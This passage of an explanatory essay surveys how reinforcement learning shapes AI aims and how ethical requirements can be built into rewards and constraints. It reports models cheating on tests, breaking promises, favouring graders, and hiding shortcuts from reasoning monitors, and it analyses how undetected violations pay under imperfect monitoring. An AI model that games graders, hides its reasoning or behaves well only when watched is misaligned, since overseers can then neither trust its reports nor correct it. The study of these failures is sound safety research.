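| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI also found, in a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes the improvement to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. If better grading helped, that would fit the view that flawed rewards had been part of the problem.

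However, how much a model cheats depends heavily on the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported cheating by every model in its security evaluations, with GPT-5.6 Sol attempting it in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios. The same month, in *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on other security tasks and found that 37.1% of their passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. An earlier audit of records from a similar benchmark had put the figure at 0.3%. Explicit warnings against cheating reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four of them cheat more.

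Low rates can also reflect an ability to recognise tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this quick study very tentative. It used a single environment, which peralice chose because it had been revealing in earlier work. On peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two had the same rate in Gray Swan's test.

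Agents can also pick up cheating from each other without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

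The habit carried over to new problems. When agents couldn't see teammates' work, 70% of those that had earlier seen a cheat succeed cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid found this effect even in agents that rarely cheated alone, so a low cheating rate in single-agent tests may not hold once agents work in teams.

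## Does good behaviour in training show good aims?

Reinforcement learning scores what a policy does in training, whatever the reason for doing it. Suppose the health assistant now tells users that herbal tea can't replace their blood-pressure tablets. It may have learned to give accurate advice, to contradict whatever the user proposes, or to say what it expects graders to approve. All three produce the same answer and earn the same reward, but they could lead to different behaviour after release. If a user proposes seeing a doctor about chest pain, an assistant that has learned to contradict people will advise against it.

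### Many policies with the same score

The expected return J depends only on how a policy behaves in the situations that arise in training. Two policies that act alike in those situations have the same J, even if they would act differently elsewhere. Suppose an assistant can receive 30 kinds of request, must either comply with or refuse each kind, and trains on 20 of them. Once training has settled those 20 choices, there are still 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to handle the other ten, all with the same J. More ratings of the same 20 kinds would not rule out any of these 1,024 ways.

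Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several hypotheses and doesn't show which is true. The 1,024 policies are still not equally likely, because a network uses the same parameters for many situations and pretraining has already given it habits. A model that refuses 20 kinds of dangerous request will therefore probably refuse a similar twenty-first, but this depends on how the network generalises, which the reward does not measure.

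Lauro Langosco and colleagues published the best-known example in 2022. They rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin, which during training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, but this only became visible when the coin was placed elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this example alongside a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray.

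These are cases of goal misgeneralisation. The reward for the coin was exactly what the designers wanted, so the remedy would have been to vary the levels rather than correct the reward. If the coin lay elsewhere in one level in ten, and running right missed it there, an agent that always ran right would earn 0.9 on average, while one that sought the coin would earn 1. This remedy works only for differences that the designers think to include.

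### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a model trained to maximise reward will not necessarily come to have reward as its goal. In the policy gradient, the reward is only a number that multiplies a change to the parameters. The change strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded action, and that processing need not include any representation of reward. For example, training made the CoastRunners boat more likely to circle the lagoon because circling had earned points, but the agent did not need any representation of the score.

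Turner's objection rules out both a quick argument for pessimism and its optimistic counterpart. If rewarding a model does not make it want reward, then rewarding honest answers does not necessarily make it value honesty. Experiments are needed to find out what the model has learned. Højmark and colleagues accept the point in their definition of reward-seeking, under which a model seeks reward only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

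They still expect reinforcement learning to encourage this. A language model is trained on text about tests, graders and AI training, so it may sometimes work out what the grader rewards and act accordingly. Suppose training is split evenly among 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind earns extra reward on 1% of tasks, whereas predicting the grader could help on all of them. Turner's mechanism would then strengthen the habit of predicting the grader, because that processing led to reward.

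Varying the training tasks would have corrected the coin agent, but it may not correct a reward-seeker. If a reward-seeker correctly predicts the grader's judgments, it gets as much reward as a well-meaning model on every new task. Training against its mistakes may only teach it more about what the grader checks.

### Measuring the grader gap

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, using checkpoints, or saved intermediate versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The written reasoning showed only part of this dependence. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

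Telling a model what the grader rewards may not reveal whether the model seeks reward, because it may suspect a test. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint returned 4, as the grader preferred. GPT-5.5, however, treated a similar conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. A reward-seeker might do the same if it thought the real grader was watching.

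The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training:

1. They chose a harmless feature of computer code that has an opposite, such as building a list in one compact expression (a comprehension) instead of a loop.
2. They generated thousands of invented articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewards the feature and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite.
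3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the feature.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their summary of the work, defines the result as

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

Here rate_f is how often the model uses feature f. G is the grader, D is the other party, the subscripts show what each prefers, and ¬f means the opposite of f. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties, 100 percentage points for one that always follows the grader, and −100 for one that always follows the other party.

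The experiment includes a second party because an earlier version without one failed. After training a model to please OpenAI's leadership, the researchers taught it that European law favoured comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, and switched to comprehensions. A model that learns only what the grader likes could make the same kind of inference about users. Giving the two parties opposite preferences removes that explanation.

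### What happened during training

The o3 checkpoints came from a training run focused on capability, with no safety training. At each of four points in the run, the researchers trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three coding features, two directions and the six possible pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap grew in every pairing that included the grader. It changed comparatively little in the others, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any authority it read about.

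The growth was clear on short Python tasks and a task involving a promise. It was smaller, and uncertain in some pairings, on more realistic programming exercises and tasks with a moral dilemma.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs with the first belief and 9% with the second, compared with 40% and 24% for the early checkpoint.

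The researchers also measured two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat by editing the tests that checked their code. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Comparison | Behaviour measured | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early and late in training | Breaking a promise | 16 | 78 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, before and after training to cheat | Using comprehensions | 33 | 86 |
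| Kimi K2.5, before and after training to cheat | Using comprehensions | 2 | 15 |

The last two rows average the grader's pairings with the three other parties on short Python tasks. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than one way of cheating. Kimi's small increase fits Redwood's impression that it had learned the cheating less strongly than GPT-OSS.

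The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any invented documents, so learning that the grader wanted task completion did not make it less honest. It became much more honest when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. This is encouraging for anyone who can convince a model that honesty will earn reward, but it suggests that the model's honesty would depend on that belief.

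### Controls and limits

The invented documents described each party's preferences but never showed an AI system following them, because the model might otherwise have copied that behaviour. The researchers also matched the amount, variety and tone of the text about each party. They examined whether later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, among other alternatives, but none adequately explained the growth.

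To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified the favoured party each time. On the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it also means that the sign of a small gap does not reliably show a model's aims.

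The gap does not show whether a model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to avoid retraining. A gap of zero does not rule out approval-seeking either, because the model may have failed to recall the documents during a task. The researchers had to adjust their method many times before it worked reliably, and more capable models might notice that someone had planted the beliefs. The evidence of growth also comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. That run had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

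Other models provide similar but less direct evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, without saying so, in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Being aware of a grader is not the same as wanting to please it, but in Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

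### When breaking a rule pays

Even an explicit penalty for breaking rules can leave an incentive to break them. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor catches them violating a safety rule. If a violation adds g to the task reward, the monitor detects it with probability q and the penalty is P, breaking the rule pays when

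g > qP

If a violation gains 1 unit of reward, the penalty when it is detected is 5, and the chance of detection is 10%, then the expected penalty is 0.5. A violation therefore raises expected reward by 0.5. Removing the incentive would require raising the penalty to at least 10 or the detection rate to at least 20%.

The average detection rate can hide this incentive. Suppose half of an agent's violations are conspicuous, with a 90% chance of detection, and the rest are quiet, with a 10% chance. The average detection rate is 50%, and a violation lowers expected reward by 1.5 on average. But a conspicuous violation lowers it by 3.5, while a quiet one raises it by 0.5. Training would therefore remove the conspicuous violations and encourage the quiet ones. The monitor would detect fewer violations but miss 90% of those that remained.

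The agent can also learn when to obey. If the same rule applies in safety exercises where detection is certain, a violation there incurs a penalty of 4. The policy with the highest reward obeys the rule in those exercises and breaks it during ordinary tasks, provided the agent can tell the two apart. Baum uses this to explain how a model can show a good understanding of safety rules when asked about them and then launch an unauthorised attack.

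Training can also reinforce reasoning that nobody scores. When an agent reasons that a rule does not apply, breaks it and earns a high reward, the policy gradient raises the probability of every token in the episode, including the excuse. Anthropic's training records for Mythos 5 only partly support this account, because such reasoning became less common as training went on. Training also cannot reinforce a violation that the agent never tries.

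Increasing the penalty for behaviour the monitor catches has a limited effect under GRPO. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to act safely, explains that GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group, so once the penalty accounts for most of that spread, increasing it further hardly changes the update. The penalty has no effect in groups where the monitor catches nothing.

Suppose four agents in a group of eight break the rule and four obey it, with the same gain of 1 and detection rate of 0.1. In about 66% of such groups, the monitor catches nobody, so every violation has an advantage of +1. With a penalty of 5, the advantage of breaking the rule averages about +0.61 over all groups, and no penalty can bring that average below +0.5. Without the division by the group's standard deviation, a penalty above 10 would make the average negative. In *TAP*'s experiments, a larger penalty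 did reduce violations, but the agents did not check more carefully before acting.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Penalising a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning can teach it to hide the shortcut rather than stop taking it. Suppose a shortcut and a successful honest attempt each earn 1, honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, and the grader subtracts 0.8 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt then earns 0.3 on average, which is more than the 0.2 for a shortcut the model mentions but less than the 1 for a shortcut it doesn't mention.

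Google found this pattern in a training run that had accidentally applied such a penalty to a model's reasoning. By the end of training, words associated with cheating appeared 61% less often, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

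Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that features of the solutions that indicate cheating became 26% more common during training. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone judging progress by the wording alone would have seen a large improvement while cheating increased.

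This was one small run and did not contribute to any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader had no access to the reasoning, and the wording in that run stayed roughly constant. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty changed what the model wrote, but weaker evidence that it increased cheating, since a flawed task reward could have caused that without the penalty.

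Golechha and colleagues tentatively found that a stronger KL penalty went with honest-looking reasoning followed by a cheat that the reasoning didn't mention. This may have a similar cause, since a KL penalty also discourages some kinds of reasoning, even though nobody intends it to hide anything. Models may differ in how easily this happens. Cheng reports that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning when instructed to.

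### What a good test score supports

A good score shows that a model can recognise what the test requires and usually does it. With enough randomly chosen questions, researchers can also use the score to estimate how often the model will behave well on similar questions under similar conditions. Those conditions include any signs that someone is grading the answers. In one small study, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark.

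A test score is evidence about a model's aims only to the extent that models with different aims would score differently. Suppose developers think their model has a 10% chance of being a reward-seeker. If reward-seekers and well-meaning models are equally likely to pass a test, a pass leaves the chance at 10%, and repeating the test a thousand times would not change that. If half of reward-seekers would fail and every well-meaning model would pass, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%.

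More informative tests therefore change what the model has reason to believe about the grader, as the grader-gap experiment does, or put the model in situations where the grader rewards the wrong thing. Hacker-Opus, which Anthropic trained on hackable environments, looked aligned until misconduct could raise its score. If training improves behaviour in situations very unlike the training examples, that is also some evidence of better aims, although a reward-seeker could behave the same way if it expected a grader there too.

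A reward-seeker may be safe to use where it knows that reliable graders check its work. Højmark and colleagues expect such a model to fail where oversight is missing or flawed, or no longer affects anything it cares about. A health assistant that gives sound advice only because it expects to be checked might become careless in a long private conversation that nobody will review.

Bad scores can mislead as well. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* describes tests in which Gemini took undesired actions after reasoning that the situation was contrived. Sometimes this reasoning made such actions more common. The model often treated the test as a puzzle that called for unconventional methods, as in the hacking contests known as capture the flag. It might behave better in a situation it treated as real. But the Anthropic models that broke into real companies in 2026 had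 explained away signs that their surroundings were real, so a developer can't dismiss a bad score just because the model treated the test as a game.

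## Can ethical requirements be written as rewards or constraints?

Developers can write an ethical requirement into the training problem instead of relying on raters' scores. They can subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, set a limit on expected harm, give avoiding harm strict priority over other aims, or accept a trained policy only if it passes a statistical test.

Suppose a delivery agent can take two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 and has a 5% chance of harming someone. The slow route earns 8 and has a 1% chance. Let R be a policy's expected reward per delivery and H its chance of causing harm. The table shows what each design would do. H may not exceed 2% in the two designs that need a limit.

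| Design | Rule | What the agent does | What the rule guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Maximise R − λH | Always fast if λ is below 50, always slow if it is above | No other policy earns as much with less harm |
| Constraint | Maximise R subject to H ≤ 2% | Fast 25% of the time | Average harm stays within the limit |
| Strict priority | Minimise H, then maximise R among the policies that tie | Always slow | Harm is as low as it can be |
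| High-confidence test | Accept a policy only if test data show H ≤ 2% with 95% confidence | Depends on the data | At most a 5% chance of accepting a policy that exceeds the limit |

The guarantees for the penalty, the constraint and strict priority apply to the best policy under each rule, which training may not find. All four designs also depend on how H measures harm. Optimisation can exploit a flawed measure, as it can any other proxy, and a limit on recorded harm does not restrict undetected harm.

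### Penalties and limits

If each delivery that causes harm carries a penalty of λ, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.05λ and the slow route 8 − 0.01λ. When λ is below 50, the agent always takes the fast route and causes harm in 5% of deliveries. When λ is above 50, it always takes the slow route and causes harm in 1%. No fixed penalty makes the agent aim for 2%. A penalty of 51 would also stop keeping the agent off the fast route if customers began to pay more for speed and that route earned 15.

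A constraint limits the amount of harm instead of setting a penalty for it. If the agent takes the fast route a fraction x of the time, H is 0.01 + 0.04x and R is 8 + 2x. With a limit of 2%, the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time and gets a reward of 8.5. Raising the limit by one percentage point would increase the reward by 0.5, so the corresponding penalty per unit of harm is 0.5/0.01 = 50.

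Many algorithms find this price by adjusting the penalty during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(H − 0.02))

Here η is a small step size. The penalty λ rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls while harm is below it. Suppose the agent adapts immediately to each new penalty. It starts on the fast route, so λ rises. Once λ passes 50, the agent switches to the slow route and stays there until λ drops below 50 again. Each update on the fast route raises λ by 0.03η and each update on the slow route lowers it by 0.01η, so the agent spends a quarter of the updates on the fast route. Average harm over this cycle is 2%, but a developer who stopped training while the agent was on the fast route would release a policy that always takes that route. Real policies change more gradually, which can dampen these swings.

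A limit on average harm does not prohibit harm. Over 1,000 deliveries, the best constrained policy harms 20 people on average, and nothing in the objective favours harming fewer. The constraint also doesn't determine who is harmed. If a quarter of the customers lived in one district, the agent could take the fast route only there. Deliveries to that district would carry five times the risk of the others, and the policy would still meet the limit and earn 8.5. Designers could prevent this by setting a separate limit for each district, but only if they thought of the problem.

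The right choice on one street also depends on the risk elsewhere. If half of the deliveries moved to a pedestrian area with no risk, the agent could take the fast route for 75% of the rest without exceeding 2% overall. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, note that the best policy in a constrained problem may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts.

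Lowering the limit to zero would turn it into a prohibition, but both routes would then violate it, so the agent could comply only by staying in the depot.

### Strict priority

A strict priority is also called a lexicographic ordering, after the way words are ordered in a dictionary by their first letter, then their second. The agent compares policies by harm and considers reward only to break ties. It therefore always takes the slow route, and would do so even if that route earned 0.01 and had a 4.99% chance of harm. If it could stay in the depot with no risk, it would never deliver anything. But staying there could hurt people waiting for medicine, so whether it is the safest choice depends on what counts as harm.

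Under the requirement that Shakerinava and colleagues call "Safety First", any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than any safe alternative. An ordinary reward can't express this priority in general. Suppose harm scores −P, a fast and safe delivery scores 10, and a slow and safe one scores 8. A gamble that causes harm with probability ε and otherwise delivers quickly is worth 10 − ε(10 + P), which exceeds 8 whenever ε is below 2/(10 + P). Even if P is a million, the agent will accept up to about a two-in-a-million chance of harm to save time.

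Shakerinava and colleagues proved that a two-part reward can express a requirement to put avoiding an unsafe outcome ahead of everything else. The unsafe outcome scores (−1, 0) and each safe outcome scores (0, u), where u is its ordinary value. The agent compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties. Under mild conditions, at least one deterministic policy is then best from every starting point. They add that strict priority suits only objectives that people would never trade off, and that such objectives may be uncommon in practice.

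Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, adapted PPO to this kind of ordering. If K₁ is the ethical objective and K₂ the task, their method raises K₁ until it stops improving at some level k₁, and then solves

maximise K₂ subject to K₁ ≥ k₁ − τ

where τ is a small tolerance. It uses an adjustable penalty like the one above, so in practice strict priority becomes a constraint whose limit comes from training. They proved that the method inherits the convergence guarantee of the algorithm underneath it. For PPO, this requires assumptions such as bounded rewards, networks of a particular two-layer form and a critic that can represent the true values. The guarantee concerns the final policy and doesn't cover harm during training.

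Skalse, Hammond and colleagues got mixed results in their own tests. In a grid with dangerous squares, lexicographic PPO was about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more reward. In a simulated road junction, every algorithm crashed about as often as a random driver, but the lexicographic ones still learned to earn more reward. The researchers describe this as failing gracefully. This is a serious weakness when the aim is to enforce an ethical requirement, because an agent that cannot learn to avoid harm will still pursue its task.

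*LPPG-RL* (2025) enforces the priority in each update instead. It chooses the direction closest to the task's gradient that does not reduce any higher-priority objective. If the ethical gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (−1, 2), the update becomes (0, 2), which removes the part that conflicts with the ethical gradient. The protection is approximate because each step has a finite size and training estimates the gradients from samples.

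### Teaching agents to share apples

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, tested a multi-agent version of lexicographic PPO. Five agents collect apples in a grid for 500 steps, and each needs 40 apples to survive. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick one up and inefficient agents in 15%, so the inefficient ones need help. A donation box holds up to 15 apples.

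An agent's individual reward is +1 for collecting an apple, −1 for donating one, and −1 for each step it spends below the survival threshold. Its ethical reward is +0.7 for donating when it has enough and −1 for taking from the donation box when it does not need to. Lexicographic PPO prioritises the ethical reward over the individual one.

The researchers then looked for the smallest weight w at which ordinary training on "individual reward + w × ethical reward" produced equally ethical behaviour. They searched between 0 and 10 by repeatedly halving the range, and did a new training run each time. The table shows how often all five agents survived.

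| Training | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reward only | 10% | 66% |
| Lexicographic PPO | 100% | 99% |
| Weighted sum, smallest sufficient weight | 100% | 98% |

The smallest sufficient weight was 2.5 with two efficient agents and about 1.7 with four. Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' individual returns and barely improved their ethical returns. A single weight can therefore reproduce a strict priority in one known environment, though no weight does so in every environment. The weight that worked with four efficient agents was probably too small with two, so designers would have to repeat the search whenever conditions changed.

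One study suggests that the two approaches can be hard to tell apart in practice. Torquet Luna (2024), in *Lexicographic Proximal Policy Optimization for Ethical Multi-Agent Learning*, trained two agents on a smaller version of the game. Her algorithm adds the ethical and individual advantages together and increases the ethical weight when learning on the ethical objective becomes unstable. The agents behaved almost exactly like agents trained by ordinary PPO with a fixed ethical weight of 10. She reports that the code available for the 2022 method did not reproduce its published results.

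In both studies, the designers decided in advance what beneficence meant and rewarded it directly. The results show that training can make an agent prioritise a stated ethical reward, but not that the reward captured everything that matters about helping others.

### Testing a policy before accepting it

Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed a different kind of safeguard in 2019. They called their methods Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a function g that is positive when a policy behaves unacceptably, here g = H − 0.02, and chooses a tolerated error rate δ. An algorithm a that learns from data D must then satisfy

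Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the data the algorithm happens to receive. A typical Seldonian algorithm uses part of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to calculate an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the approach by predicting students' grades without favouring either sex and adjusting insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients.

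Suppose δ is 5% and the candidate always takes the slow route, so its true rate of harm is 1%. With 200 test deliveries, it passes only if none causes harm, which happens 13% of the time. With 1,000, it passes if no more than 12 cause harm, which happens about 79% of the time. The best constrained policy has a true rate of exactly 2%, so it would nearly always fail. The test therefore favours policies with a margin of safety and rejects many acceptable ones when data are scarce.

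The guarantee assumes that the test data resemble the conditions of use and that developers don't keep testing policies until one passes. If they tested 20 policies that were just over the limit, each on fresh data, they would have up to a 64% chance of accepting at least one. Developers also need a g they can measure. Low blood sugar is straightforward to measure, but whether an assistant manipulates its users is much harder.

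### Fairness as a penalty

Fair-PPO applies the penalty design to fairness between groups. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, consider a sensitive attribute, such as a mobility impairment, that should not affect what an individual receives. They use three definitions of fairness:

- Demographic parity holds if the groups with and without the attribute have the same average expected reward.
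- Counterfactual fairness holds if each individual's expected reward would stay the same in an otherwise identical world where everyone's attribute was reversed.
- Conditional statistical parity holds if the groups have equal averages among individuals who share a legitimate characteristic, such as the urgency of their medical need.

The algorithm subtracts λ times a penalty from PPO's objective. For demographic parity, the penalty is

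α |G₁ − G₀| + β |V₁ − V₀|

where G₁ and G₀ are the two groups' average rewards in the last episode and V₁ and V₀ are the critic's average predictions of their future rewards. The first term responds to past inequality and the second to expected inequality.

One test environment simulates a hospital that receives 300 patients a day. Impaired patients move slowly and need an escort. Three learning agents assign escorts, send patients to wards and move doctors between wards. The table compares Fair-PPO with PPO and two earlier fairness algorithms, FEN and SOTO.

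| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in rewards between groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

The fairest setting narrowed the gap by 22% but also cut the number of patients treated by 35%. Another setting narrowed the gap by 3% with almost no drop in patients treated, and a third widened it slightly. SOTO had a wider gap than PPO but treated more than twice as many patients, so impaired patients may well have been better off under SOTO. PPO was also a weak starting point, since it sent only 6% of patients to the ideal ward.

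The other environment is a game in which two teams grow and eat berries, and half of each team can move only every second turn. In the paper's first version, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported that Fair-PPO reduced the gap between fast and slow agents by up to 50–60%. Under the policy that was fairest by demographic parity, the fast agents' rewards fell by 56% and the slow agents' by 53%. Because the penalty measures an absolute gap, cutting everyone's reward by 55% would by itself shrink the gap by 55%. Philosophers call this levelling down, where groups become more equal because everyone has less.

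La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge that increasing fairness reduced efficiency. Designers could discourage levelling down by adding a minimum reward for each group, but none of the three definitions includes such a minimum, so adding one would be a further ethical choice.

Common definitions of fairness can also conflict. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes demographic parity as proportional representation in a system's outcomes, and equal opportunity as equal error rates or predictive performance across groups. Suppose 80% of loan applicants in one group would repay, and 50% in another. A lender who could predict repayment perfectly would satisfy equal opportunity by making no errors in either group, but would violate demographic parity by approving 80% of one group and 50% of the other.

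Less accurate lenders face the same problem. If, in both groups, a lender approves a share t of those who would repay and a share f of those who would default, the groups' approval rates differ by 0.3 × (t − f). The rates are equal only when t = f, and then the lender's decisions carry no information about who will repay. A designer who wants useful decisions must therefore choose between equal approval rates and equal error rates.

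### What a reward cannot express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In 2021 David Abel and colleagues asked whether such rewards can express every task a designer might want. They considered tasks described as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. For each type, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them. They also gave efficient methods that, in a small, fully known environment, either find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

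Equal treatment is an ethical requirement with this problem. Suppose the delivery agent serves two neighbourhoods in random order and may take either route, as long as it uses the same one in both. A Markov reward scores each delivery separately, so a policy's return is the sum of a part from each neighbourhood. The returns of the two consistent policies, fast–fast and slow–slow, therefore add up to the same total as those of the two inconsistent ones, fast–slow and slow–fast. This means no choice of rewards can make both consistent policies score higher than both inconsistent ones.

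Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate extended the analysis in 2023 to three further kinds of task. For tasks with several objectives, they showed that a single Markov reward can express the task only if the task ranks policies as some weighted sum of the objectives would. This rules out strict priorities among objectives and the aim of maximising whichever objective scores lowest. They found similar limits for most attitudes to risk, such as preferring a guaranteed return of 8 to an even chance of 0 or 17. The third kind, modal tasks, concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, an agent can satisfy "Always remain able to return to the depot" without ever returning.

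These results limit one form of reward, not reinforcement learning as a whole. If the state also records which route the agent last used in the other neighbourhood, rewarding the agent for matching it makes consistent treatment optimal. Designers can also use several objectives or add a term that depends on the whole policy, as Fair-PPO does with the gap between group averages. Skalse and Abate point out that specialised algorithms can learn many of the tasks that a single Markov reward cannot express. But designers have to know which facts about the past or which comparisons between people matter, and recording everything relevant can make the state too large to learn from.

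### Objections from moral philosophy

More expressive rewards would not settle what they ought to express. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed formal target is enough to keep an increasingly capable and autonomous system aligned with human values. The first part of his case uses David Hume's distinction between facts and norms:

1. Training data record facts about what people chose, said or approved.
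2. Facts alone never entail what anyone ought to do.
3. Therefore training data alone cannot determine the ethical content of a reward.

The earlier evidence on raters suggested that ratings may not reflect genuine preferences. Even when they do, collecting more ratings does not show which preferences should count.

The usual reply is to add an ethical premise, for example that a system should do what informed people would approve of, and use the data to work out what that implies. Spizzirri answers that this only moves the problem, because the added premise is itself a moral commitment. He is right, but the same is true of every practical use of evidence in ethics, including a hospital ethics committee's. Developers therefore have to choose and defend an ethical premise, but it doesn't follow that a system trained on a good one would behave badly.

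A further objection comes from Isaiah Berlin's view that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. A scalar reward can't represent options that cannot be compared. Such options are not simply equal in value, because a small improvement to one need not make it the better choice. Suppose someone cannot rank keeping a patient's secret against warning the patient's family. If the two were equal in value, a slightly quicker warning would be better than keeping the secret, but many people would still be unable to rank them.

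A designer who uses several objectives can list the options that no other option beats on every objective and leave them unranked. But the system must eventually act, and Spizzirri argues that it can then only apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person each time. Giving some objectives strict priority over others doesn't remove the need to rank the options. The two-part rewards of Shakerinava and colleagues drop the assumption that a large enough benefit can justify any risk, but still assume that any two options can be compared.

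However, people have to act even when values conflict, and they can choose one option without believing it is better on a common scale. A hospital can adopt a confidentiality rule through a fair procedure and still admit that something important was lost. A reward could implement that rule, as long as nobody mistook its numbers for measurements of the values.

Spizzirri also objects that fixed targets go out of date. Designers define a value in terms of the world they know, and a widely used AI system changes that world. For example, they might define consent as a user's explicit approval. If users later become attached to an assistant that has learned to win their trust, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant would meet the original definition while undermining the reason for it.

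Developers can reply that they retrain their systems regularly. Spizzirri answers that new ratings may still use the old concepts, so raters who understand consent as explicit approval would keep rewarding it. This seems too pessimistic as a general claim, because people do notice when a concept no longer fits and revise it, as legislators do when they amend a law. Spizzirri objects only to targets that cannot be revised, and he accepts that fixed ones are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. His argument is strongest against a system that acts for long periods without review.

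### Training under moral uncertainty

Developers who don't know which ethical theory is right can try to represent that uncertainty in training, as Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman proposed in 2021. Their method gives each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct, and its own scores for the agent's actions.

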